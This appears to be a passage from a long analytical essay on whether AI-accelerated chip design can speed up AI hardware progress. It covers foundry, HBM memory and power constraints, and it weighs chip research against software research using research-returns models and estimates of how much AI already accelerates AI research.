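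The calendar shows the stages running one after another, although OpenAI started coding before its specification was complete. It includes time saved by AI only between RTL and tape-out, although Codex also saved time in bring-up. It also leaves out about three months between the first hires and the architecture concept.

If future models made the work from RTL to tape-out instant and halved both the architecture work and the seven months before deployment, the project would take 11.5 months, including six for manufacturing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that a foundry makes an accelerator's logic about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, so most of the six months is ordinary factory time.

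Overlapping projects, like OpenAI's, let a lab release chips more often, but they don't shorten the loop in which better chips and better models improve each other. On this schedule, each round of that loop would take well over a year, even if design were instant.

### Where past hardware progress came from

Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* reports that a single GPU's speed at AI inference rose 1,000-fold in the decade to 2023, and the company's chief scientist, Bill Dally, has broken that gain down into factors. Three of the factors in the table come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing*, and the figure for process nodes comes from Nvidia's own account. The factors multiply to give 1,000, so the shares compare their logarithms.

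| Source of the gain | Factor | Share | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 40% | Chip designers, if models still work with less precise numbers |
| Changes to the arithmetic units and instructions | 12.5 | 37% | Chip designers |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 | 10% | Chip designers, if a model has enough zeros |
| Process node, from 28 to 5 nanometers | 2.5 | 13% | Foundries and equipment makers |

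Tom's Hardware credits the 12.5-fold gain to the way Nvidia's Hopper GPUs mix 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Dally has elsewhere stressed complex instructions, which start many calculations at once. Complex instructions seem the more likely explanation, because smaller numbers already have their own row in the table.

By this account, designers controlled almost nine-tenths of the progress. Nvidia designs chips and leaves the manufacturing to others, so Dally has some reason to emphasize design. The breakdown also counts speed per GPU, which doesn't account for price. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the price of Nvidia's flagship rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022, though the newer chip still did 17 times as much computation per dollar.

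Another Epoch AI measure leaves out the gains from number formats. It multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that doubles its operations by halving the bits scores no higher. On this measure, Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the 2016 flagship and 37 times the performance per dollar. The per-dollar gain works out to about 49% a year over nine years, which matches Epoch AI's trend for all AI chips sold since 2023. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers adds another factor of about four.

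The 16-fold gain from smaller number formats will be hard to repeat. Epoch AI says common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go further. Without that gain, Dally's 1,000-fold improvement over a decade would have been 62.5-fold, or 51% a year instead of about 100%. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes specialization as a way to keep improving performance "at least temporarily". Designers' large share of past progress is therefore a poor guide to how much they can add in the next decade.

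Dally's factors don't include memory, which has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth doubled every four years. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows about 20-fold in ten years, and memory capacity and bandwidth grow less than sixfold. Chip designers choose how many stacks of HBM to use and when to adopt a new generation, but memory makers determine how fast each stack is.

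Chip designers also have little control over packaging. TSMC already mass-produces packages five times as large as the biggest area its machines can print in one exposure, and is developing versions nine and 14 times that area, according to *台积电法说会*, 张's report on TSMC's October earnings call. Larger packages hold more dies and memory, which makes each accelerator faster but doesn't necessarily lower the cost per unit of work.

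Part of an in-house chip's price advantage comes from avoiding Nvidia's margin rather than from hardware progress. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e has about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the GB300 at what Nvidia charges, which includes a high margin. Avoiding that margin saves a lab money once, but doesn't make the chip do more work.

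Better chips also account for less than half of the growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Performance per dollar contributes a factor of 1.49, so the remaining factor of 1.7 must come from higher spending, mainly on more chips, and factories have to expand to make them.

### Wafers and packaging in late 2026

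In June, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told reporters that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). The shortage continued into the fall. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026) reports that TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, even after checking its customers' finances and access to power. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (Yicai, 2026) reports a less definite forecast from the same call, in which Wei said the gap between demand and supply was large but he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow.

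TSMC has an interest in telling investors that demand is strong, but it is also backing the forecast with $60–64 billion of capital spending this year. According to 박, its capacity has historically grown by a mid- to high-single-digit percentage a year. TSMC doesn't usually add capacity for a process node once it has reached its target, but it is making an exception for 3 nanometers, which Jalapeño and Rubin both use. Its new 3-nanometer factories should start production on these dates:

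| Location | Start of production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional factory | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

TSMC is also converting 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer production and plans to more than double its 2-nanometer capacity in 2027. But a company that finished a 3-nanometer design today would have to compete for existing capacity for at least several months. The additional Tainan factory that TSMC announced in October 2026 won't produce anything for at least 14 months after the announcement.

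Until recently, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited AI chip production more than logic wafers did. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. They could get more logic wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers. Epoch AI expects this to become harder as AI chips such as Rubin move to 3 nanometers (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026).

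Some manufacturing steps, such as packaging, can expand quickly. The capacity of CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging process for accelerators, grew from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Epoch AI found that this eased the shortage during 2025, but demand has since caught up. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of packaging and of both leading nodes.

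Customers may find other packaging suppliers sooner than they find another foundry like TSMC. On its July earnings call, TSMC said that competing packaging firms would help its wafer business, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. When another firm packages an accelerator, TSMC can package one more and sell the wafers for both.

### Memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may be the hardest limit for the next two years. SK Hynix, a leading supplier, expects the memory shortage to last through 2030 and has long-term contracts for more than half its 2027 and 2028 capacity (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Customers have requested more than twice the HBM the company can ship, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026). Buyers often order more than they need in a shortage, so the real gap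 is probably smaller.

The industry has the money to expand. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won in one quarter, about twice the minimum of 40 trillion won it has said it will spend on capacity in all of 2026. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and even for ASML's machines. But equipment takes time to build and install, and memory makers may also fear a glut, since a factory that looks profitable in 2026 could open just as demand falls. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) warns of overcapacity later.

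The memory shortage limits what smaller circuits can achieve. Epoch AI estimates that by late 2025, HBM made up almost two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, and logic dies about 13%. Making the logic die 10% cheaper would cut the total component cost by about 1.3%. The chip would still need as much HBM, unless its designers used the spare area to reduce memory traffic, for example by adding on-chip storage.

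A new chip program also needs memory. Han (2026) reported in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* that memory makers had already completed much of their 2027 allocation by August, the same month Anthropic confirmed its chip team. Even if Claude helped the team finish a design unusually early, Anthropic or its partners would have to secure memory early too, probably before they knew exactly when the chip would be ready.

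### Power

Electricity limits some companies more than chips do. SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI is one of them, and that grid connections often take longer than building the data center or delivering the hardware. Some operators avoid the wait by generating their own power with gas turbines, which xAI's Colossus 2 data center relies on heavily.

TSMC is more optimistic about power after sending its own staff to check American data centers. Wei reported that the results were good and that cloud companies were well prepared. TSMC has reason to prefer that answer, but both accounts can be right. A cloud company that ordered its grid connection years ago may be waiting for chips, while OpenAI, which has grown very quickly, may be waiting for data centers with enough power to run them.

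Power needs will keep growing even as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI gives two different rates of improvement for leading chips. One is about 40% more work per watt each year, and the other is a doubling every 2.7 years, or about 29% a year. At either rate, because the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold annually, each year's new chips draw 1.8 to 1.9 times as much electricity as the previous year's.

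Epoch AI also estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about 2.1 years (25 months) to build, almost the same as Jalapeño's 26 months from architecture to deployment. If instant design cut the chip's schedule to 17 months, an operator would have to start building the data center about eight months before starting work on the chip to have both ready at the same time.

SemiAnalysis expects most of the obstacles to OpenAI's next goal of 100 megawatts to come from hardware production and data center operation. Peddie agrees that these, rather than the chip's design, are the main constraints, though that account draws heavily on SemiAnalysis.

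### Whose chips get made

When factories are full, a new chip design mainly changes who gets their output. Chen reports that Amazon has sent more AI chip designs for manufacture and that its chip unit, Annapurna Labs, has received more 3-nanometer capacity at TSMC. Nvidia and Apple still take most of TSMC's advanced capacity. Google's share seems to be growing too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, around 65% more than in the second. Some of that increase came from growth in total supply, but some of the wafers and memory would otherwise have gone into other chips.

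A million stacks of HBM would supply 125,000 GB300 GPUs, which use eight each, or about 167,000 Jalapeños, which use six. Making Jalapeños instead of the GPUs would therefore yield a third more chips, but only about 11% more work at peak throughput on DeepSeek R1, because each Jalapeño does less than a GB300. OpenAI would gain far more than 11% if it received stacks that would otherwise have gone to another company, but most of that gain would be a transfer from that company.

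This rule has exceptions. The world gets more AI chips if a lab outbids a phone maker for logic wafers or uses a foundry that other AI companies have passed over. Strong orders also lead TSMC to build more factories, though these take years to add supply.

Designers can also sometimes stretch the supply of parts. According to Nexithon Technologies, Nvidia cut the memory bandwidth of its Rubin systems by 13% so that more of the available HBM4 would qualify. If the cut is from the earlier figure of 22 terabytes a second per GPU, the new figure is about 19. Each chip is slower during decode, but Nvidia can sell more of them, and few design changes increase the number of chips so directly.

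### What better and faster design can still add

Even when manufacturing limits the supply of chips, a better design helps by getting more work out of each wafer, watt and stack of HBM. This matters most in a shortage, when buyers can't get more computing power by ordering more chips.

Recent inference hardware suggests that these gains can be large. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power. The first estimate also includes memory and communication between chips, so capacity grew almost 1.8 times as much as computing power alone would suggest. Part of the gain came from faster memory, which memory makers supplied, but chip designers decided how to use it.

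Faster design also makes it easier to adopt new memory. A team has to choose a chip's memory early in the project, so a shorter project lets it choose closer to the chip's release. If memory bandwidth doubles every four years, choosing nine months later gives the chip about 14% more bandwidth. Jalapeño's designers adopted HBM4 before Google or Amazon did, which fits this argument, though they might have made the same choice on a longer schedule.

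The gain from delivering the newest technology sooner can be larger still. If performance per dollar improves 49% a year, a chip that reaches customers nine months earlier is worth about 35% more relative to other chips on sale at the time. One that arrives three months earlier is worth about 10% more. A company gets this gain once, when it shortens its cycle. Its later chips also arrive earlier, but the yearly rate of improvement stays the same unless AI also makes each design better.

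The third possibility is more specialized chips. When a chip takes three years and $500 million to design, a company has to sell or use it for many kinds of work. If design were faster and cheaper, the company could make a chip for one kind of work, such as decode for very long conversations, and replace it when demand changed. But every new design would still need its own mask set, at about $40 million, and its own bring-up. A specialized chip can also sit idle when the mix of work shifts, which is why OpenAI chose to run prefill and decode on the same hardware.

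A rough upper estimate of the overall effect starts from the same 49% a year. If two-thirds of this growth, measured in logarithms, depends on design, and AI speeds up that part 1.35-fold, hardware progress would rise to about 64% a year. If spending kept growing at its current rate, the computing power sold each quarter would then grow about 2.7-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. The difference would be valuable over several years, but most of the growth would still depend on how many chips factories can make. This is an upper estimate because it assumes that every chip project speeds up as much as Jalapeño may have, and that faster projects bring proportionally faster progress.

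### AI inside the factory

AI could also ease the manufacturing limits by speeding up research on lithography, materials and production, but there is much less evidence for this than for AI speeding up chip design.

Lithography is one of the clearer examples of manufacturing time limiting the gain from faster software. Light blurs as it passes through a mask's tiny patterns, so software has to calculate a distorted pattern that will print correctly. In March 2024, Nvidia announced that TSMC was putting its cuLitho software into production to do this. Nvidia said that 350 of its GPU systems could replace 40,000 CPU systems, and that generative AI then doubled the speed. Most of the gain therefore came from GPUs rather than AI. The software also saves time mainly before manufacture, and a wafer still spends months in the factory.

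The best-known result for materials is from 2023, when Google DeepMind reported that its GNoME model had predicted about 380,000 stable crystals. To be useful in a chip factory, a material must also form an even layer across a whole wafer, survive hundreds of later steps and work reliably for years, which engineers can only establish with experiments.

AI might help fastest by raising yield. If better fault detection raised the share of working dies from 70% to 77%, the same factory would produce 10% more working chips without new machines. Wei said in October that TSMC was raising the output of its existing factories, but he didn't attribute this to AI.

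TSMC's plans leave little room for a sudden acceleration before 2028. The company expects volume production on A14, its next major node, in 2028. It plans to start using High-NA EUV, ASML's newest type of lithography machine, in 2030, when Wei thinks it will be mature and affordable enough. AI-assisted research might improve these technologies or bring later ones forward. If it doubled the pace of process improvement, new nodes would bring a 6.25-fold gain over a decade instead of Dally's 2.5-fold. Assuming no further gains from number formats, total progress per GPU would rise from 51% to about 66% a year. This increase is about as large as the upper estimate for faster design, but it would take much longer to arrive because companies would first have to build the machines and factories.

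### Who gains if design gets cheap

When two inputs are useful only together and one gets cheaper, the owner of the scarce one can usually charge more. If many companies can design a good accelerator, they will compete for the same wafers and memory, and much of the benefit will go to TSMC and the memory makers, as it already does. SK Hynix's operating profit was about 80% of its revenue in the third quarter, and TSMC's was 59%. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that suppliers see TSMC asserting its bargaining power more openly.

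Nvidia probably has the most to lose from faster chip design, because its margins depend partly on how hard its designs are to match. But it has large supply commitments and a long history with TSMC, and a language model can't give a new competitor either of these. Large labs and cloud companies can gain by signing long contracts or paying for factories in advance. A small company with an excellent AI-generated design might wait years for enough memory to build it. The "designless" companies that Ricursive hopes to create would therefore do best with older process nodes and ordinary memory, at least while the shortage lasts.

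New factories could change this, but even Elon Musk's Terafab project may not reduce TSMC's role much. TSMC is discussing whether it could use capacity there, and Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any such factory. A fall in AI spending would free up capacity sooner. A company could then have a good design made within months, and the time AI saves in design would matter more. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak despite the company's record profits, so investors take the possibility of a fall in AI spending seriously.

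The concentration of manufacturing also matters for export controls. The United States and its allies restrict China's access to advanced lithography machines, HBM, logic dies and finished AI chips. Cheaper chip design wouldn't get around the controls on manufacturing. Huawei already designs its own accelerators but has to make them through a separate supply chain, and Epoch AI estimates that they were only about 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025. Since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72% in the United States.

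Better design could still help Chinese companies get more from the factories they have. By Dally's figures, the move from 28 to 5 nanometers brought only a 2.5-fold gain by itself, so an old process handicaps a single chip less than it might seem. A shortage of chips and HBM is harder to make up for. If AI spreads design skill widely, export controls on finished chips would become easier to work around, and the effect of export controls overall would depend more on those covering equipment and memory.

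Some American rules already treat manufacturing capacity as something countries compete for. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, a seller who wants a license to export Nvidia's H200 to China must show that the sale won't reduce the capacity available to American customers. That is hard to show while HBM is sold out, because a memory stack used in a chip for China can't be used in one for an American buyer, whoever designed the chips.

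## Whether AI research effort will go to chips or to software

AI labs will probably keep putting most of their research effort into software. A better algorithm can bring gains within months on chips the lab already has, whereas a better chip takes about two years to arrive. Chip research would become more attractive if software research ran short of computing power for experiments. AI models may also soon do enough research for labs to pursue both.

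### What one more hour of work gains

A lab has to divide its staff, its AI models' labor and its computing power among many projects. It gets the most from them when an extra hour would gain as much in one project as in any other. If an extra hour gains more on software than on chips, the lab should move hours to software. As it uses up the easy software improvements, the gain per hour falls, and at some point an extra hour on chips becomes just as valuable. A lab can therefore think software is the better use of its resources and still want some chip designers.

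The table compares three kinds of work, using the usual length of a training run and the schedule of OpenAI's Jalapeño.

| | Kernel | Training method | Circuit in the next chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before use | Days | About three months | At least a year after tape-out |
| What one trial takes | Minutes on an accelerator | A training run, small or very large | Minutes to hours of design software on ordinary processors |
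| Scoring | Automatic, for speed and correct results | Partly automatic, but small runs can mislead about large ones | Automatic for area, delay and equivalence |
| Effect on installed chips | Makes them faster | Makes better use of them | None |

Mistakes are also easier to fix in software. An engineer can replace a faulty kernel the same day, but a faulty circuit may require a respin (revising and remanufacturing the chip), which costs $50–100 million.

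Software can improve chips that are already installed, but this advantage shrinks quickly if a lab is growing fast. If its computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for sales of AI chips, today's chips will provide only 16% of the total in two years. A 3% software improvement made today helps every chip from the start, while a 3% better chip design helps only the chips installed after two years. At that growth rate, the software improvement adds four times as much computing as the chip improvement over three years, but only 1.8 times as much over four. The calculation assumes that the software stays useful, but many kernels don't. OpenAI says each new model family still needs new kernels on Jalapeño.

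### How research turns into progress

Economists usually model research with an equation like the one in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025):

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of a technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, for example, the same effort produces half as much growth once the technology is four times as good.

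The returns parameter, r, is λ divided by β. For software, Davidson explains it as the number of times software doubles when total past research doubles. It matters because doubling software efficiency lets a lab run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

Suppose r is 1.2 and the lab has done 100 units of research so far. Doubling its software requires multiplying that total by 1.78, which takes 78 more units. The next doubling takes another 139 units, or 1.78 times as much work. But the AI researchers now work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes only 0.89 times as long as the first. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

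The first doubling in the table takes six months. The table assumes that AI does all the research and never waits for experiments.

| Returns parameter | Second doubling | Fourth doubling | Time for all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17 months | 136 months | 17 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 2 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 4.2 months | 20 months |
| 3.6 | 3.6 months | 1.3 months | 13 months |

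These values have a basis in published estimates. Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), used a central estimate of 1.2 for r in software, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. Researchers at Epoch AI had studied several kinds of software a year earlier. According to Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, they found that r may be above 1, but the evidence was imperfect and varied by kind of software. With estimates this wide, we can't use the model to predict whether software progress would speed up or fizzle out.

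For chips, the usual source is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb. The paper examines Moore's law, the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Sustaining that trend took 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore grew by about 7% a year while transistor counts grew by about 35%, which puts r at roughly 5.

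That is far above the estimates for software, but it doesn't by itself mean that the effort should go to chips. The value of r measures the gain from doubling all past research, and doubling takes far more work in an old field than in a young one. If people have put 10,000 researcher-years into AI algorithms and a million into chips, adding 1,000 to either would improve software by 12% or chips by 0.5%. The gains would be equal only if past chip research came to about 42,000 researcher-years.

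The figure of 5 may also be too high for the future, since it comes from decades when transistors had much more room to shrink. It is based on transistor counts and the whole industry's research, including manufacturing, so it is weak evidence about accelerator design. Some of that research also needs laboratories and equipment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests an exponent of 0.7 for the thinking part of research in general, based on labor's share of research spending. With no additional equipment, ten times as much thinking would then count as only five times as much research.

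A lab's own accelerator is much newer than the chip industry. OpenAI's chip team had fewer than 100 people and was less than two years old at tape-out, so it probably left many improvements unexplored. This may be why early language models could still save 10–15% on some of Jalapeño's circuits. An hour of AI labor on such a circuit could easily gain more than an hour on an algorithm that thousands of people have studied, even if chip research as a whole yields less.

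### AlphaEvolve's four results

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve worked on both chips and software, which allows a comparison within one system. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. Google DeepMind announced these results in May 2025:

| Target | Improvement | Available |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centers | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average | In use for over a year by the announcement |
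| A kernel for training Gemini, Google's main model | 23% faster, which cut training time by 1% | On existing chips |
| A kernel for attention | Up to 32.5% faster | On existing chips |
| An arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Removes unnecessary bits | In a later TPU |

The scheduling result is the most valuable of the four that Google quantified, because it applies to the whole fleet. For a company with a million machines, a 0.7% gain is equivalent to 7,000 extra machines. The large speedup of the Gemini kernel had a small overall effect because the kernel was a small part of training. If making it 23% faster saved 1% of training time, it had taken up only about 5% of that time.

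The circuit change probably added nothing to the finished chip. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its paper that the ordinary synthesis software found the same simplification later in the design flow. Google fairly presented the change as a demonstration that AI can improve RTL early, but only its three software results had measurable benefits.

AlphaEvolve's first results are still good evidence that software gains arrive sooner, but they are a poor guide to how large chip gains can be. They include only one circuit, and AI has improved since. In November 2025, a team including the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AlphaEvolve had matched the best known solutions to most of 67 mathematical problems and improved on several. OpenAI's changes to AMD's production designs in 2026 go well beyond AlphaEvolve's removal of a few spare bits.

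### Whether software research will run short of computing power

Researchers test a new algorithm by training models with it, which takes accelerators. If a lab had ten times as much AI labor but the same number of chips, it might have more ideas than it could test. More ideas would then add little, but chips that did more work per dollar would let the lab run many more experiments.

Davidson sets out this argument, and a series of replies, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) It can be stated with a formula that economists use for factories:

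speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is computing power and L is research labor, and both equal 1 today. The number ρ describes how well one can replace the other. When ρ is below zero and K stays fixed, adding labor has less and less effect, and the speed of software progress approaches a ceiling. The table gives that speed relative to today if computing power doesn't grow.

| Labor, relative to today | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
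|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | Unlimited |

Epoch AI had used −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing, to argue that an acceleration driven only by software would die down before software became ten times as efficient. Davidson gives a range of −1.2 to −0.15 for other parts of the economy, which would limit progress to between 2 and 100 times today's speed.

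The same formula can estimate the value of better chips. If ρ is −0.4 and a lab has 100 times today's labor, doubling that labor would speed up progress by 9%, while doubling the computing power would speed it up by 80%. If ρ were 0, doubling either would speed it up by 41%. So as a lab's AI labor grows, the case for spending some of it on chips depends more on ρ.

Davidson thinks the figures from the wider economy are too pessimistic. They come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital changed by about a factor of two, and applying them to AI means extrapolating over several factors of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, while AI systems doing research could become smarter and faster as well. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee.

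A second reply is that researchers need experiments, not computing power itself, and a more efficient algorithm reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Skeptics answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count. Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the number of such experiments has fallen over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. This weakens the skeptics' case, but labs also hired many more researchers in that decade, which could have hidden a slowdown.

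A lab could also make progress in several ways, such as designing better experiments, extrapolating from small ones or improving a model's tools, and it would choose whichever needed the least computing power. Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, in which case the limit would hardly matter at first. Forethought very tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would rise 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

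Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labs can substitute between computing power and researchers, based on what the labs bought. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers between 2014 and 2024. If labs respond to a small change in relative prices with a large shift toward computing power, the two are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). A value above 1 means that labor can make up for a shortage of computing power.

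Their first estimate was 2.58, which would remove the ceiling. They then counted experiments near the size of each lab's largest models instead of raw computing power. Each of these experiments took more computing power as models grew, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers without running more large experiments contributes nothing.

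We can't tell from the data which of the two estimates is right. Nobody outside the labs knew how much computing power went to research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what went to training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of large experiments the same in every year and at every lab, and the second estimate depends on that number.

One way labor could replace computing power is through better choice of experiments. Suppose a lab's researchers need 100 experiments to settle a question, and an AI model can choose 50 of the same size that would settle it. The lab could then settle twice as many such questions with the same computing power. That gain is about as large as the increase in computing power per dollar from a new Nvidia generation, and the lab would have it immediately, on the chips it already owns. Experiments close to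 the size of the largest models may leave less room for clever choices, though.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks this year examining research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

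*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a wide range around the main estimate, from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. The estimate drops to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding bears directly on the value of better chips, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

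In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a METR researcher who didn't work on the assessment estimates how much labor such a speedup would take. Overall progress comes from training compute as well as algorithms, so doubling its pace through software alone requires algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If experiments and labor matter equally, labor has to grow by roughly the square of the speedup in algorithms, or about four to nine times after allowing for uncertainty. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

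Cotra's figures are a useful check on the dispute over computing power. In the earlier table, ten times as much labor speeds up software progress 2.4-fold if computing power is a serious limit and 3.2-fold if it isn't. The evidence from Anthropic is far too uncertain to show which figure is right. Both sides can therefore accept that AI has roughly doubled the pace of software progress, and they will disagree sharply only when AI labor reaches about 100 times the human level.

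*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI deserves less of the credit for that acceleration. A lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but this research compute is a separate input. Using a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45, Tadepalli finds that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

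With those exponents, doubling both inputs doubles the speed of progress, and labor accounts for 55% of the gain. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, in line with Tadepalli's result. If this is right, much of the recent speedup in software came from having more chips to run experiments on, which strengthens the case for better chips.

Forecasters have given more weight to METR's higher figure. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that AI by itself now speeds up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. All its forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

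Estimates of how much AI helps have disagreed before. In August, the AI Futures Project was weighing estimates of the coding speedup that ranged from 1.04 times, in a METR study that probably understated it, to 4 times, in a survey of Anthropic's staff. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are getting harder to measure.

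The forecasts affect whether a lab should work on chips or software today. If AI can replace the best researchers during 2027, a chip that a lab starts designing now will arrive too late to help build that AI. Even Jalapeño reaches full output only in 2028. A lab that believes the forecast would work on algorithms and buy whatever chips it can get. It would have more reason to invest in its own chips if it expected slower progress.

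### What the labs' spending shows

Labs have small chip teams and very large bills for computing power. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has disclosed $895.4 billion in commitments, with another $150–175 billion in estimated compute payments. A $500 million chip design would equal less than 0.06% of the disclosed commitments, though some of those may be for things other than computing power.

Those bills show that Anthropic values computing power very highly. They are much weaker evidence of its view of chip research, because buying finished chips is the fastest way to get more computing power. The size of the team isn't a good measure either, since design partners do much of the work.

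Small improvements are also worth a lot because the bills are so large. If half of Anthropic's commitments pay for computing power, hardware that did 3% more work per dollar would be worth about $13 billion, or 26 times the cost of a chip design. Anthropic couldn't get all of that value, because it has already committed to buying other companies' hardware. A 3% improvement in its serving software would apply to those purchases too, and it would come sooner. This probably explains the labs' behavior better than doubt about chips does.

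In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that the public should be able to see how labs allocate their computing power. If labs reported chip design separately, outsiders could track the balance between chip and software research directly instead of guessing from job listings.

### Enough AI labor for both

A lab can move AI labor between chip design and algorithm research more easily than it can move staff. It can't quickly turn an expert on training algorithms into a verification engineer, but the same AI model can work on both. The two kinds of work also compete little for accelerators, because chip design software mostly runs on ordinary processors and needs accelerators mainly for the AI model itself.

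If computing power does limit software research, a lab with abundant AI labor can move a lot of it to chip design without slowing its software research much. With ρ at −0.4, a lab that has 200 times today's labor could give half of it to chip design and lose only 8% of its speed in software. With ρ at 0, it would lose 29%. So chips would get the most attention when a shortage of computing power was limiting software research the most.

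*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI progress that lets the same hardware do more research from progress that lets AI take over tasks only people could do before. A better chip mainly provides the first kind, by running more copies of a model. If people still have to do a few essential tasks, those tasks will limit the pace of research however many copies the lab runs. Training a more capable model could remove that limit, but better chips help with this only if they can train models, which Jalapeño can't do.

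Chip and design-tool companies also decide where AI research effort goes. Nvidia, AMD and Synopsys can use the same models as the labs, and they earn money from better chips or design tools, so they don't face the same choice between chips and algorithms. OpenAI's work with AMD has already put AI-made improvements into a flagship GPU. Even if every lab spent all its own effort on software, these companies would still pay to use AI for chip design.
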